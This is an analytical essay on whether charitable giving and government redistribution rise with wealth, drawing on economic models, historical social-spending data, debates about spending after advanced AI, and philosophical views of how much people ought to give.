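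In the same essay, Forethought describes people as currently dividing their money between themselves and others in roughly fixed proportions. People who learn that some charities do far more good per dollar than they had thought rarely increase their giving much. This behaviour can be pictured as a bargain between a selfish and an altruistic part of the same person. If both parts have the same kind of diminishing returns, the split stays the same at any income. If only the selfish part's returns diminish, the altruistic part's share grows as income rises.

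A fixed split fits the national record but not the finding that a household's giving rises faster than its pay. Both the record and the finding would follow if, as suggested earlier, people judge how well off they are by comparison with others. Suppose satisfaction depends on c/r, where r is what other people typically consume. One more unit of consumption is then worth c^(-η)·r^(η−1). When a single household gets a raise, r doesn't change and the household's giving responds as before. When the whole country grows richer, c and r rise together, so the value of another unit falls only in proportion to 1/c. With γ = 1, giving then grows at the same rate as consumption, whatever η is.

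Setting η = 1.5 and γ = 1 reproduces an elasticity of about 1.5 when one household's income rises and 1 when a whole nation's does. Two numbers are easy to fit, so this is more an illustration than a test. With these values, the giving ratio wouldn't change if AI made everyone ten times richer, but people who became far richer than everyone else would give a larger share. Even those people might not give a larger share if they mostly compare themselves with one another. A founder with $10 billion whose friends have $100 billion may not feel especially rich.

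Competition for status works in a similar way. Some goods, such as the best house on the bay, are valuable largely because other people can't have them. Their supply is fixed, so their prices rise as bidders get richer, and they can absorb almost any amount of money. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine rivals who each want more galaxy-sized art installations than the other.

A commenter on Matthew Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) makes a good argument that altruists could end up directing most physical resources even if the giving ratio, measured in money, stayed low. Suppose 90% of people, weighted by wealth, compete for status and 10% want to do as much good as possible. The status seekers might bid up the price of land on Earth or of the prettiest stars, leaving the altruists to buy most of the computing power cheaply. The money paid for status goods also goes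 to sellers, who can spend it on something else. The argument fails if people start competing for status through computing power itself, which the commenter thinks unlikely.

The model also assumes that the things people can buy stay the same. Much of what rich people now spend money on, from air travel to fertility treatment, wasn't for sale two centuries ago. Longer life would be a particularly large addition. People soon run out of ways to make a year more comfortable, but if they could buy extra years, they might value the thousandth as much as the first. In that case η would be close to zero, and the share they give could fall as their wealth grows.

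People with children take longer to run out of private uses for money. A person with four children and sixteen grandchildren who wanted all 21 family members, including themselves, to live at the $224,000 threshold in the limiting case would need about $4.7 million a year before giving anything away. That is trivial compared with a large fortune, so bequests hold down giving by the very richest only if these people care about a long line of descendants or about the size of the fortune itself.

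The desire for influence could raise or lower the giving ratio. Founders who give away shares lose votes in their companies, which is a reason to keep the shares. But donations to universities, research institutes and campaigns buy another kind of influence, and the desire for that may not weaken much as people get richer. If so, the giving ratio would rise even if people were no more generous.

General growth also reduces the need for help. As a society gets richer, the changes that make it cheaper to help others also tend to make it cheaper for people to help themselves, as Moorhouse points out in the comments on *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse 2025), a summary of a longer essay. In the model, α falls while c rises. Moorhouse notes that animals are an exception, since they don't get richer when people do.

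### The argument about a very rich future

None of these explanations rules out a rising share at much higher levels of wealth. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the people who make society's decisions after advanced AI to be millions or even billions of times richer than people are today. At that scale, small differences in the exponents have a large effect on the share. If the share is 2% at $100,000, a millionfold rise in consumption leaves it at 2% if η/γ is 1, but raises it to about 12% if the ratio is 1.14, Heinemann's estimate of the long-run American elasticity, and to 56% if the ratio is 1.3. The historical data aren't enough to distinguish these three ratios with any confidence, and nobody knows whether the exponents would stay constant over such a range.

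Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that most resources will eventually go to whichever of people's wants has the slowest-diminishing returns, but they doubt that this has to be altruism. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or want to collect galaxies for their own sake. They conclude that a larger share of resources will probably go to altruistic ends in future, but that this argument is not a strong reason to expect most resources to go there.

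Matthew Barnett (2023), in *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement*, is more pessimistic. Barnett predicts that if people learn to make AI systems do what they want, they will use those systems mainly to raise their own consumption. Barnett's evidence is how people spend money now. The median American household devoted only 3.1% of its spending to gifts and charity in 2019, even though incomes had multiplied many times over in the preceding centuries. Barnett also cites meat, which most people keep eating even though many dislike the suffering involved.

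In a reply, the computer engineer Wei Dai suggested that once everyone is much richer, selfish desires will be fairly easy to satisfy, and moral aims, which can absorb any amount of resources, will then dominate. Dai acknowledged that he might just be failing to imagine what else people would buy. Barnett answered that it is very unclear whether selfish desires can be satisfied in this sense, and that people today aren't obviously more altruistic than their poorer ancestors.

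Barnett has the better evidence, but it comes from a range of incomes at which most people still want plenty of ordinary things, so it is weak evidence about someone who owns a large part of a solar system. Hardly anybody has yet been rich enough to test Dai's view. Today's billionaires come closest, and they fit either view depending on whether their giving is measured as a share of income or of spending.

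Wealth might also change what people care about, which in the model means raising α. OscarD, another commenter on MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary, argues that richer and happier people have more time and emotional capacity to think about ethics, and that just ending the worst childhood deprivation would probably improve people's morals. Moorhouse agreed up to a point, but replied that for the very rich, thinking about ethics still competes with other uses of free time, and that social competition still affects their behaviour.

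Altruists' share of wealth could rise even if no one became more altruistic. Forethought considers the possibility that altruists will save more than others because they care about people in the distant future, and so come to own more. If they began with 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grew by 4% a year while everyone else's grew by 1%, they would own about 16% after a century and 78% after two. They would give very little in the meantime, so a low giving ratio today doesn't rule this out. But a dynasty or a fanatical movement can save just as much, and if people settle the most important questions soon after advanced AI arrives, there won't be time for slow compounding to matter.

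### Giving alone and giving together

Because each person in the model decides alone how much to give, concentrated wealth produces more giving, at least with these exponents. One person with $30 million gives away $20 million. If the same money were spread over 294 people with $102,000 each, they would give only about $590,000 in total, because none of them would come close to satisfying their own wants. This is one reason total giving could rise as AI fortunes grow, even if most people were no better off.

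Agreement among donors can have a much larger effect. In its essay on moral public goods (things that many people want to exist for moral reasons), Forethought imagines ten billion people who each have $10,000 to spend on basic necessities, a private luxury, or something everybody values a little, such as new and flourishing societies. A dollar of luxury is worth 0.025 to its owner, while a dollar spent on the shared good is worth 0.000000000005 to each person. Acting alone, everyone spends $400 on necessities, $9,600 on luxury and nothing on the shared good.

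Now suppose an agreement binds all of them. If each person moves one dollar to the shared good, it receives $10 billion, which is worth 0.05 to every person, twice as much as the luxury that dollar would have bought. Each person now spends $100 on necessities and $9,900 on the shared good. The share spent on the shared good rises from zero to 99%, although nobody has become more generous.

But each person would do even better by letting the others pay. Milton Friedman made the same point about private charity in 1962, arguing that people might willingly help relieve poverty if they were sure everyone else would too. Forethought had hoped that very capable AI would make voluntary contracts of this kind workable, but found the problem surprisingly hard to solve, and puts more trust in elected governments that can tax. And if people devote a fixed percentage of their money to moral aims regardless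 of what it achieves, an agreement that multiplies the effect of each dollar won't persuade them to spend more.

### Generosity and doing what is in fact good

A high giving ratio is valuable only if the money does some good. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish two motives that usually go together. Someone who wants to help the poor, and believes that this is the best thing to do, would carry on even after learning that something else was better, while someone who wants to do whatever is best would switch. Only the second person is likely to end up supporting a cause that seems strange today but turns out to matter most. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that this motive is rare and that better advice from AI wouldn't make it common. They point out that politicians pick advisers who already share their outlook. Greater wealth could therefore multiply spending on misguided ideologies as easily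 as on good causes.

Large-scale cooperation carries the same risk. Forethought gives the examples of people jointly paying to punish wrongdoers excessively, which would do harm, or to create vast nature reserves in space, which it thinks would do no good. It would rather they spent the money on themselves.

Spending on oneself has value too. Barnett notes that if everyone were rich, a world where people spent their money on themselves wouldn't be obviously worse than one where they spent it on each other. The worry is about those who have nothing to spend, including animals. Even if the share given stayed the same, it could help poor people a great deal if the fortunes were large enough. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander makes this point half-jokingly in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, where a 10% pledge from an AI founder who owns galaxies leaves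 everybody else with at least a moon.

### What would settle the question

The most direct evidence would come from people whose wealth jumps and stays high, such as early employees of a company that goes public. If private wants run out, the share of their spending that they give away should keep rising for years after they have bought a house and a boat. If people adjust to new neighbours and habits, that share should rise at first and then level off. Researchers would need to follow them for a decade or more and record whom they compare themselves with. A period of fast national growth that left relative incomes unchanged would also help, since only the view that private wants run out predicts that people would then give a larger share.

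Experiments could estimate γ separately. Suppose donors who care about results learn that a charity does ten times as much good per dollar as they had believed. In the model, someone with γ = 1 gives the same amount as before, while someone with γ = 0.5 gives about ten times as much. Forethought observes that people rarely respond to such news, which suggests that γ is near 1 or that donors don't think much about results.

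Estimating η is harder. *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited*, a survey-based paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports median values for the curvature of people's preferences from 0.6 to 13.2, depending on the kind of choice. The curvature is strongest in choices involving altruism, but those choices probably reflect both exponents at once. Mistakes about η also distort estimates of α, since a rich donor's larger gift may mean only that the money matters less to them. *Altruism or Diminishing Marginal Utility?* (Gauriot, Heger and Slonim, 2018) shows with simulations that researchers who impose the wrong curvature can badly misjudge how altruistic people are, especially when they compare groups.

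How the very rich leave their estates will eventually show what they were saving for. If most of the money goes to charity, they were largely delaying their giving, and the share they give over a lifetime is far higher than annual figures suggest. If it goes to heirs who save it in turn, Barnett's view looks stronger. Many of the largest technology fortunes belong to people in their forties and fifties, so the answer may be decades away.

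## Why governments redistribute more as countries grow richer, and where that stops

Americans have given about 2% of GDP to charity for half a century, but their government's social spending grew from 0.6% of GDP in 1910 to about 19% in 2010. The spending figures come from *Social spending and the welfare state*, by the economic historian Peter Lindert, and cover health, pensions, unemployment, family support and housing, but not schools. Most other rich countries went through a similar change.

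### From poor relief to a fifth of GDP

Lindert's estimates show social spending as a percentage of GDP.

| Country | 1880 | 1910 | 1930 | 1960 | 1980 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 10.2 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| France | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 13.4 | 20.1 | 31.0 |
| Sweden | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 10.8 | 24.8 | 26.3 |
| United States | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 7.3 | 12.8 | 19.4 |
| Japan | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4.1 | 10.0 | 21.3 |

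The rise was neither steady nor inevitable. Britain's social spending, mostly relief for the poor, was 2.7% of GDP in 1820. Parliament cut that relief sharply in 1834, and by 1890 social spending was down to 0.8%, even though industry had made the country much richer. Lindert's admittedly arbitrary threshold for a welfare state is social spending of at least 20% of GDP, which no country reached until Germany and the Netherlands did around 1967. The 2010 figures are a little high because the financial crisis had lowered GDP and put more people on benefits.

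Charity had never come close to this scale. Private and religious charity was below 1% of national income everywhere between 1500 and 1820, except briefly in the Netherlands, according to Lindert's patchy evidence. Even if the welfare state had displaced all of it, charity and government redistribution combined would still have grown many times over.

Our World in Data's *Public social expenditure as a share of GDP* (2025) joins Lindert's early figures to two OECD datasets, giving a series from 1880 to 2024. The OECD changed its definitions between the two datasets, so the long-run trend is more reliable than small differences between distant years. The average across OECD countries was about 21% of GDP in 2024. Eurostat, which defines benefits more broadly, puts the European Union's spending at 27.3% of GDP in the same year, with Finland highest at 32.5% and Ireland lowest at 12.4%, according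 to EUbusiness' *EU spending on social benefits 2024*. (Ireland's figure is misleadingly low, because foreign companies book large profits there and inflate its GDP.)

Richer countries devote a larger share of GDP to social spending. Among 70 countries around 2010, Lindert finds a correlation of 0.77 between this share and GDP per person.

### Spending on the poor and spending on everyone

Most of this money doesn't go to programmes for the poor. Lindert also breaks social spending down by purpose, as a percentage of GDP. The 2010 totals differ slightly from those above because this breakdown uses an earlier version of the OECD data.

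| Country | All social spending, 1910 | Welfare and family, 1910 | All social spending, 2010 | Pensions and health, 2010 | Welfare and family, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1.4 | 0.7 | 22.5 | 13.9 | 3.9 |
| France | 0.8 | 0.3 | 30.7 | 22.0 | 2.9 |
| Sweden | 1.0 | 0.7 | 26.3 | 15.8 | 3.4 |
| United States | 0.6 | 0.3 | 19.3 | 14.7 | 0.7 |

Welfare and family payments made up about half of British social spending in 1910 and about a sixth in 2010. In the United States they rose by only 0.4% of GDP in a century, while pensions and health care rose by more than 14% of GDP. These welfare figures leave out some help for poor people, notably free medical care, which counts as health spending, but they include child benefits that go to comfortable families.

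Pensions have grown faster than the number of old people. Lindert splits their cost into two parts:

pension spending as a share of GDP = old people's share of the population × average pension as a share of GDP per person

In France in 2010, 17% of people were 65 or over and the average public pension was 80% of GDP per person, so public pensions came to 13.6% of GDP. A century earlier, 8.4% of the French were that old, and the average payment per old person was only 3% of GDP per person. In southern Europe, eastern Europe and South America, Lindert finds that pension systems favour people who held better-paid formal jobs, including civil servants and soldiers.

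Programmes that serve everyone can still redistribute a good deal. Suppose one person earns $20,000, another earns $100,000, and both pay a fifth of their income for a health service worth $12,000 to each. The poorer person pays $4,000 and has a net gain of $8,000, while the richer one pays $20,000 and has a net loss of $8,000. A pension that rises with past earnings and contributions redistributes much less, because it mostly moves money from a person's working years to their retirement.

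For that reason Fisher-Post and Gethin (2023), in *Government Redistribution and Development*, treat contributory pensions and unemployment insurance as deferred pay. Even excluding these programs, they find that redistribution rises with national income. Across 151 countries, they estimate that all other taxes and public spending narrowed the gap between the top 10% and the bottom half by an average of about 10% in 1980 and 20% in 2019. In the average African country the poorest half receives less than 2% of national income in transfers, compared with over 6% in Europe and the United States.

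Nearly all of the effect comes from spending. Taxes alone reduce the gap by only about 2% in the average country, because sales and other consumption taxes offset progressive income taxes. Rich countries' taxes are no more progressive on average than poor countries'. A government can therefore redistribute more with fairly flat taxes, as long as it collects a lot of revenue and spends it broadly.

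### Wagner's law and its limits

In the 1880s and 1890s, the German economist Adolph Wagner predicted that public spending would grow faster than national income as countries developed. *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-run Government Expenditure* (Durevall and Henrekson, 2010) summarizes his reasons. Crowded industrial societies need more regulation and law enforcement. People whose basic needs are met want more education, culture and welfare. And some investments, such as railways, were too large for private companies to finance or created monopolies that the state should run.

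Economists usually test the law with this equation:

log(government spending ÷ GDP) = α + β × log(GDP per person)

The law holds if β is above zero, which means the government's share rises with income. If β is 1, the share doubles whenever income per person doubles.

Gallegati and Tamberi (2022), in *Long swings in the growth of government expenditure*, estimated β, the percentage change in government spending's share of GDP for each 1% rise in income, for 17 developed countries. The average was 0.97 between 1880 and 1939, but only 0.22 between 1975 and 2018. At the earlier value, a doubling of income would raise government spending from 10% of GDP to almost 20%. At the later value, it would raise spending from 40% to about 47%. In six of the countries, including Britain, Canada and Germany, β was negative after 1975. The estimates are shaky because, in each period, the tests for most countries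 didn't confirm that income and the spending share move together in the long run.

Durevall and Henrekson studied Sweden and the United Kingdom from the early nineteenth century onward and found that Wagner's law fits both countries only from about 1860 to the mid-1970s, when governments were building school systems, health services and pensions. They also reviewed more than forty studies published since the early 1990s. About 35% supported the law outright, 30% supported it only with extra control variables or for particular kinds of spending, and 35% found no support.

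The law had to weaken eventually, because government spending can't exceed GDP for long. Swedish government spending had reached 60% of GDP by 1980. With a β of 0.97, another doubling of Swedish incomes would have pushed it to about 118%. Sweden's share fell to 54% by 2006, while Britain's stayed at about 43%.

European governments have shown no general tendency since then to spend a larger share of GDP as incomes rise. Cevik and Dominguez (2026), in *Wagner in the Balkans*, studied the years from 1990 to 2024. Because a government's own spending can affect growth, they isolated the part of each country's growth that came from growth in its trading partners. Faster growth was associated with slightly lower public spending relative to GDP, especially in countries with high debts.

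Ageing could still push spending up. Durevall and Henrekson find that the link between income and spending reappears for the whole period from 1920 to 2006 once they account for the proportion of children and old people. Public pensions cost OECD countries an average of 8.8% of GDP in 2023–24, and the OECD's *Long-term projections of public pension expenditure* forecasts a rise to 10.0% by 2050. Some governments have resisted this pressure: Germany since 1987 and Sweden since 1992 have let spending per old person grow more slowly than GDP per working-age adult, without cutting it in real terms.

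The public also presses governments to do more, though less strongly where the state already does a lot. In an OECD survey, the share of people who wanted their government to do more ranged from 90% in Chile to 53% in Denmark, which already has extensive social programmes. Across all countries surveyed, only 5% wanted their government to do less.

### What the median voter would choose

Wagner thought prosperity itself created demand for public spending. In contrast, Meltzer and Richard (1981), in *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government*, built a model in which redistribution depends on who votes and how unequal incomes are. The government taxes all earnings at one rate and pays everybody the same amount. People with below-average incomes gain from this, but higher taxes discourage work and leave less to share. Each voter weighs the two effects, and the tax rate that wins is the one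 preferred by the median voter, who is in the middle of the income ranking.

A simple version assumes that when the tax rate is t, each person's payment equals mean income × (t − λt²/2). The second term is the income lost because of the tax, and λ measures how costly taxation is. Raising the rate slightly costs the median voter an amount proportional to their own income and brings in an amount proportional to mean income × (1 − λt). The voter wants to stop where the two are equal, which gives:

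preferred tax rate = (1 − median income ÷ mean income) ÷ λ

Suppose mean income is 100, median income is 80 and λ is 1. The formula gives a tax rate of 20%. At that rate the median voter pays 16 and receives 18, for a gain of 2. At 10% they pay 8 and receive 9.5, and at 30% they pay 24 and receive 25.5, gaining 1.5 in both cases. If median income were 60, the voter would want a rate of 40%. If taxation were twice as costly, with λ at 2, the preferred rate would be 10% with a median of 80 and 20% with a median of 60.

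In this model, doubling everyone's income would leave the tax rate unchanged, because the ratio of median to mean income would stay the same. Growth leads to more redistribution only if it raises the mean faster than the median. The other way to increase redistribution is to extend the vote to poorer people. When only the rich can vote, the decisive voter has an above-average income and wants no redistribution.

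British history in the 1830s fits this quite well. The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to more middle-class men with property, but not to most workers. Two years later the new Parliament cut poor relief. Lindert's research on 1880 to 1930, summarised in Our World in Data's *The Rise Of Social Spending (1880-1930)*, also suggests that democracy, ageing and religion raised social spending more than income growth did.

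### The Robin Hood paradox

The model's other prediction, that more inequality leads to more redistribution, has less empirical support. Meltzer and Richard (1983) reported evidence for it, but *Does the median voter model explain the size of government*, which applied the model to American states between 1979 and 1991, found little. Luo, Pickering and Santos Monteiro (2017) also note in *Inequality and the Size of Government* that researchers often reject it.

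In 2004 Lindert described what he called the Robin Hood paradox, that governments redistribute least where inequality is greatest. Latin American and African countries have long combined very unequal incomes with weak social insurance. The poorer and more unequal societies of earlier centuries also did little for their poor.

Lindert has since softened the claim in *The Rise and Future of Progressive Redistribution* (2017), which compared incomes before and after taxes and benefits in 53 countries around 2013. Taxes and benefits reduced inequality in every country, but he found that more unequal countries did not clearly redistribute more or less than others. He thinks the paradox still holds in some comparisons, partly because countries that publish no suitable data tend to be poorer and less egalitarian.

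One possible explanation for these mixed results is that money influences policy more than votes do. Rich people can fund campaigns and lobby, and they gain more from doing so as their incomes rise further above everyone else's. Lindert suspects this too but considers the statistical support mixed.

Voters also don't simply maximise their own incomes. *Value in equality*, a 2025 policy brief from the International Panel on Social Progress, examines why demand for redistribution stagnated in Western countries as inequality rose from the 1980s. It points to beliefs about whether poor people deserve help, a preference for equal opportunities over equal outcomes, and racial hostility. According to *Demand for redistribution in the age of inequality*, poor people sometimes oppose redistributive policies and rich people very often favour them. It also argues that strained public finances and changes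 in party politics have eroded support for parts of the welfare state.

The position of the middle class may affect redistribution more than overall inequality does. Durevall and Henrekson describe a "social affinity" theory, from Lindert and others, in which middle-income voters support more redistribution when they are close to the poor and far below the rich. Two countries with the same ratio of median to mean income could then have quite different politics. If the poorest people are far below the middle, or belong to a different ethnic group, the median voter may see benefits as meant for other people.

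Cause and effect can also run the other way. Fisher-Post and Gethin find that countries with more redistribution have less inequality before taxes and transfers. If decades of public schooling and health care have raised poorer workers' earnings, a country with a generous state will appear to need little redistribution.

### Revolt, war and growth

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that redistribution spread because elites feared revolution. A ruling class facing riots could promise higher benefits, but the rioters have good reason to doubt that it will keep paying once the unrest ends. Giving people the vote makes the promise more believable, because they can defend their gains at the next election. The theory depends on ordinary people being able to disrupt the economy or overthrow the government, a power that AI could reduce.

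The timing of many reforms supports the theory that governments make concessions to avert revolution. Britain extended the vote in 1832 and 1867 after serious unrest, and statistical work has found that European countries were more likely to widen the franchise when revolutions broke out nearby. Otto von Bismarck introduced social insurance in Germany in the 1880s partly to draw workers away from socialism, but without giving parliament more power. The theory explains how redistribution started better than it explains why redistribution grew so much after 1945, when most rich democracies faced no serious threat of revolution. Lindert notes that social spending began growing rapidly in the same era that voting rights spread, but he warns that studies of the link can't fully rule out other causes.

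Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argue in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) that mass warfare led countries to tax the rich heavily. When governments conscripted millions of men, voters could demand an equivalent financial sacrifice from the wealthy, especially from those profiting from the war. Countries that mobilised large armies in the First World War raised their top tax rates far more than countries that didn't. Top rates fell from the 1970s onward, after decades without mass conscription for a major war.

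This is good evidence about top tax rates, but top rates are a poor guide to redistribution. Lindert traced American redistribution back to 1913 and found that it didn't follow the large swings in the top rate. The Second World War raised the average tax on income and wealth, but largely because the share of households paying income tax rose from the richest 4% to about 75%. Sweden, which stayed neutral in both world wars, spent 24.8% of GDP on social programmes in 1980, compared with 15.6% in Britain.

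A related theory, the "ratchet effect", holds that public spending jumps in wars and other crises and never falls all the way back, because people get used to higher taxes. Gallegati and Tamberi find surges in government spending before each world war, but also in the 1960s, when governments were expanding welfare states in peacetime. Durevall and Henrekson tested the ratchet effect and concluded that it isn't a general cause of government growth.

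The most optimistic argument comes from the economist Benjamin Friedman's *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005). He thinks people compare their living standards with their own past and with their neighbours'. When most people are doing better than they used to, they worry less about their rank and become more willing to help others and accept newcomers. When incomes stagnate, they guard what they have. In his view, generosity depends on whether living standards are rising, so a very rich country that stops growing could become less generous.

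Friedman draws on American and European history. The United States passed civil rights laws and created Medicare, public health insurance for older people, during the boom of the 1960s, while economic stagnation often coincided with hostility towards immigrants and minorities. He acknowledges that the New Deal is an exception, because the country built much of its welfare state during its worst depression. American social spending rose from 0.6% of GDP in 1930 to 6.2% in 1940. The recent European evidence that faster growth slightly lowers public spending relative to GDP doesn't support his argument either, although it concerns budgets rather than attitudes.

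If a country's average income soars but its typical income barely rises, the Meltzer–Richard model predicts that the median voter will demand a larger share, while Friedman's theory predicts that the same voter will become more anxious and less generous. Western experience since 1980 doesn't clearly support either prediction, since public support for redistribution has been flat while actual redistribution has often grown.

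### Have taxes and benefits kept pace with top incomes?

Researchers disagree about whether rich countries have redistributed more or less in recent decades, partly because they measure redistribution differently. They usually start from the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same income to 100 when one person has all of it. Suppose taxes and benefits cut the coefficient from 40 to 30 in one decade and from 50 to 40 in a later one. Lindert would say that redistribution held steady at 10 points, while the OECD would say that it fell from 25% of the original inequality to 20%.

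The OECD emphasises a fall in redistribution since the mid-1990s, while Lindert sees no clear change between the 1980s and the 2010s. He adds that recessions in Finland, Sweden and Norway temporarily raised benefits in the mid-1990s, which makes the later decline look larger. The economist David Coady finds that redistribution has risen over four decades and doesn't find a fall since 1995. In Britain, redistribution fell by 4.2 Gini points while Margaret Thatcher was prime minister, but it had recovered by 2014.

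American redistribution has risen by about 9.5 Gini points since 1913, according to Lindert, with short reversals under Ronald Reagan and George W. Bush. Since 1970 it has grown more slowly than social spending because Medicare and state pensions expanded faster than help aimed at the poor.

More redistribution doesn't necessarily keep pace with top incomes. In the estimates by Bozio and colleagues described earlier, the pretax gap between the top tenth and the bottom half of Americans doubled between 1975 and 2015. To keep the after-tax ratio at its 1975 level of about 5, taxes and public spending would have had to remove almost 70% of the pretax gap, but they removed about half.

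Economists disagree about how much top incomes in the United States have risen. Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman estimate that the top 1% received about a tenth of national income before tax in 1980 and about a fifth in 2014. Gerald Auten of the US Treasury and David Splinter of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimate that the share was only about 14% in 2019. They also find that the top 1%'s share after taxes and benefits has changed little since the 1960s, whereas Piketty, Saez and Zucman find a large increase. If Auten and Splinter are right, American redistribution has nearly kept pace with top incomes.

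Both teams use the same tax returns, but these cover only about 60% of national income. They have to decide how to allocate the rest, which includes untaxed pension savings, health insurance paid by employers, profits that companies keep and income that people hide from the tax authority.

One of the main disputes is over who receives hidden business income. Piketty, Saez and Zucman allocate it roughly in proportion to reported business income, so much of it goes to the top. Auten and Splinter rely on random tax audits, which find a lot of it among people who reported modest incomes. Their critics reply that ordinary audits often miss offshore accounts and complicated partnerships, which very rich people are more likely to use.

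The teams also differ over who benefits from public services such as defence and policing. Piketty, Saez and Zucman assign these in proportion to people's income after taxes and cash benefits. Auten and Splinter assign half that way and divide the other half equally among everyone. If such spending is 18% of national income and the top 1% has 15% of disposable income, the proportional method credits the top 1% with services worth 2.7% of national income, and the half-and-half method with about 1.4%. The choice of method alone changes the top 1%'s share by more than a percentage point.

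The Congressional Budget Office, which defines income more narrowly than either team, finds a clear rise in the top 1%'s share since 1979 even after taxes and benefits. Auten and Splinter have shown that earlier estimates based only on tax returns exaggerated the increase, partly because a 1986 tax reform led many business owners to report profits on their personal returns instead of keeping them inside companies. But their finding of almost no change after tax depends on several debatable assumptions all being correct, and it seems more likely that American redistribution has grown without fully keeping up with rising inequality.

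## Does the duty to give grow with wealth?

American giving has roughly kept pace with income, and government social spending has grown faster, but these trends don't show how much people ought to share. On almost any view, someone with more money owes a larger sum. It is harder to say whether they also owe a larger percentage of their money, and how the duty changes if growth leaves fewer people in need.

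### Singer's argument

Much of the modern debate starts from *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. He was writing in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people from East Bengal into refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would cost about £464 million, and the world had given £65 million. Britain had given less than £15 million of that, and had already spent more than £275 million on developing the Concorde airliner.

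The argument has three premises:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
3. People in rich countries can prevent such suffering by giving up things that matter far less.

Singer concludes that affluent people ought to give, and that it is wrong not to. He compares giving to wading into a shallow pond to save a drowning child, which would only muddy the rescuer's clothes. He thinks it makes no moral difference how far away the child is or how many other people could help.

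The second premise is the strong version of Singer's principle. It requires people to give until another gift would cause them as much suffering as it relieved, and Singer accepts that this would leave them living almost like the refugees. The moderate version requires them to prevent something very bad unless they would have to sacrifice something morally significant. They could then stop giving earlier, since falling into poverty is a significant loss. Singer prefers the strong version but argues that even the moderate one would slow down the consumer society and perhaps end it.

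The philosopher John Arthur pointed out a loophole in the moderate version. People who sincerely believe that dressing well is morally significant owe very little under it. Singer conceded in a later postscript that this makes the duty too easy to avoid. The strong version is harder to avoid, because few people would say a new coat is as important as a life.

### What happens when incomes double

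Suppose an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone whose income is twice as high. A dollar is then worth about 71 times as much to a person living on $700 a year as to a person living on $50,000. The lower income is close to the World Bank's former poverty line of $1.90 a day. If the richer person's income doubles to $100,000, the ratio doubles. Under the strong version, that person should keep giving until the ratio is close to 1, so nearly all of the extra $50,000 should go to others. A donor who needs $20,000 to live on and keep working would go from giving $30,000 (60% of income) to giving $80,000 (80%).

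If a whole country's income doubles, everyone can afford to give more, but together they owe no more than it takes to meet the need. Singer made this point in response to the puzzle that if everybody gave as much as they could, the refugees in his example would receive more than they could use. He argued that people who give later can see what others have given and owe only what is still missing. His argument would no longer apply if nothing bad remained that people could prevent without sacrificing too much.

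In a hypothetical country with an income of 1,000, people could meet a need of 100 abroad but give only 20. The shortfall is 80, or 8% of their income. Their income then doubles to 2,000, growth abroad cuts the need to 60, and they still give 20. Their total duty has fallen from 10% of income to 3%, and the shortfall has halved to 40. They owe less than before, but their failure to give it is harder to excuse because closing the shortfall would now take only 2% of their income.

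In the real world, too, ending extreme poverty has become much easier for rich countries to afford. In *The Life You Can Save* (2009, revised in 2019), Singer cites estimates that raising everyone to the $1.90 line would have taken $300 billion in 1980, about three times all official foreign aid. By the revised edition, the figure had fallen to $80 billion, less than half of foreign aid and 0.16% of the GDP of OECD countries. These figures cover only the poverty gap, and the real cost is several times higher.

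The duty to give needn't end when extreme poverty does, though. In *Having Too Much* (2017), Ingrid Robeyns, a philosopher at Utrecht University, also counts homelessness, untreated mental illness and climate change among the urgent needs that money could help to meet. She sees no reason to think that a homeless person at risk of freezing in Chicago needs help less urgently than someone in a famine. If all these needs count, total need could fall much more slowly than extreme poverty does.

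### Five rules for how much to give

The simplest rule is the tithe, a tenth of income. It is the traditional Jewish rate, and many Protestants accept it. People who take the pledge of Giving What We Can, an effective altruism organisation, promise to give at least 10% of their income until they retire.

Singer recommends that the public give on a rising scale, with marginal rates like those of an income tax. For Americans, the scale starts at 1% for incomes between $40,000 and $81,000 and reaches 50% on the part of an income above $53 million.

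His own strong principle goes much further. It has no fixed dollar figure, so the table below assumes that the donor keeps $20,000, which is generous compared with a refugee's living standard. The philosopher Toby Ord follows a milder rule of this kind. In 2009 he set himself a living allowance and decided to give away what he earned beyond it, according to Giving What We Can's *How much money should we donate to charity?*

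Liam Murphy, a legal philosopher at New York University, argues in *The demands of beneficence* (1993) that the duty is limited to a fair share, which is what people would have to do if everyone else did their part. The table sets this share at 0.3% of income because Sahoo and colleagues estimate that nearly ending extreme poverty would cost about that share of world GDP. Murphy's principle covers all good causes, so the true share could be higher, and the rich would owe more of it if the split were progressive.

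Robeyns's view, limitarianism, is that nobody should have more money than they need for a fully flourishing life. She illustrates this limit with €200,000 a year, which the table treats as dollars.

| Rule | Income of $50,000 | Income of $500,000 | Income of $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tithe | $5,000 (10%) | $50,000 (10%) | $5 million (10%) |
| Singer's public scale | $500 (1%) | $49,760 (10%) | $15.6 million (31%) |
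| Comparable sacrifice | $30,000 (60%) | $480,000 (96%) | $49.98 million (almost 100%) |
| Fair share | $150 (0.3%) | $1,500 (0.3%) | $150,000 (0.3%) |
| Ceiling of $200,000 | Nothing | $300,000 (60%) | $49.8 million (almost 100%) |

These figures ignore income tax. The tithe is ten times as demanding as Singer's scale for someone with an income of $50,000, but only a third as demanding for someone with an income of $50 million. Americans with incomes above $10 million already give about 8.6%, far more than the fair share in the table, though most of it doesn't go to the very poor.

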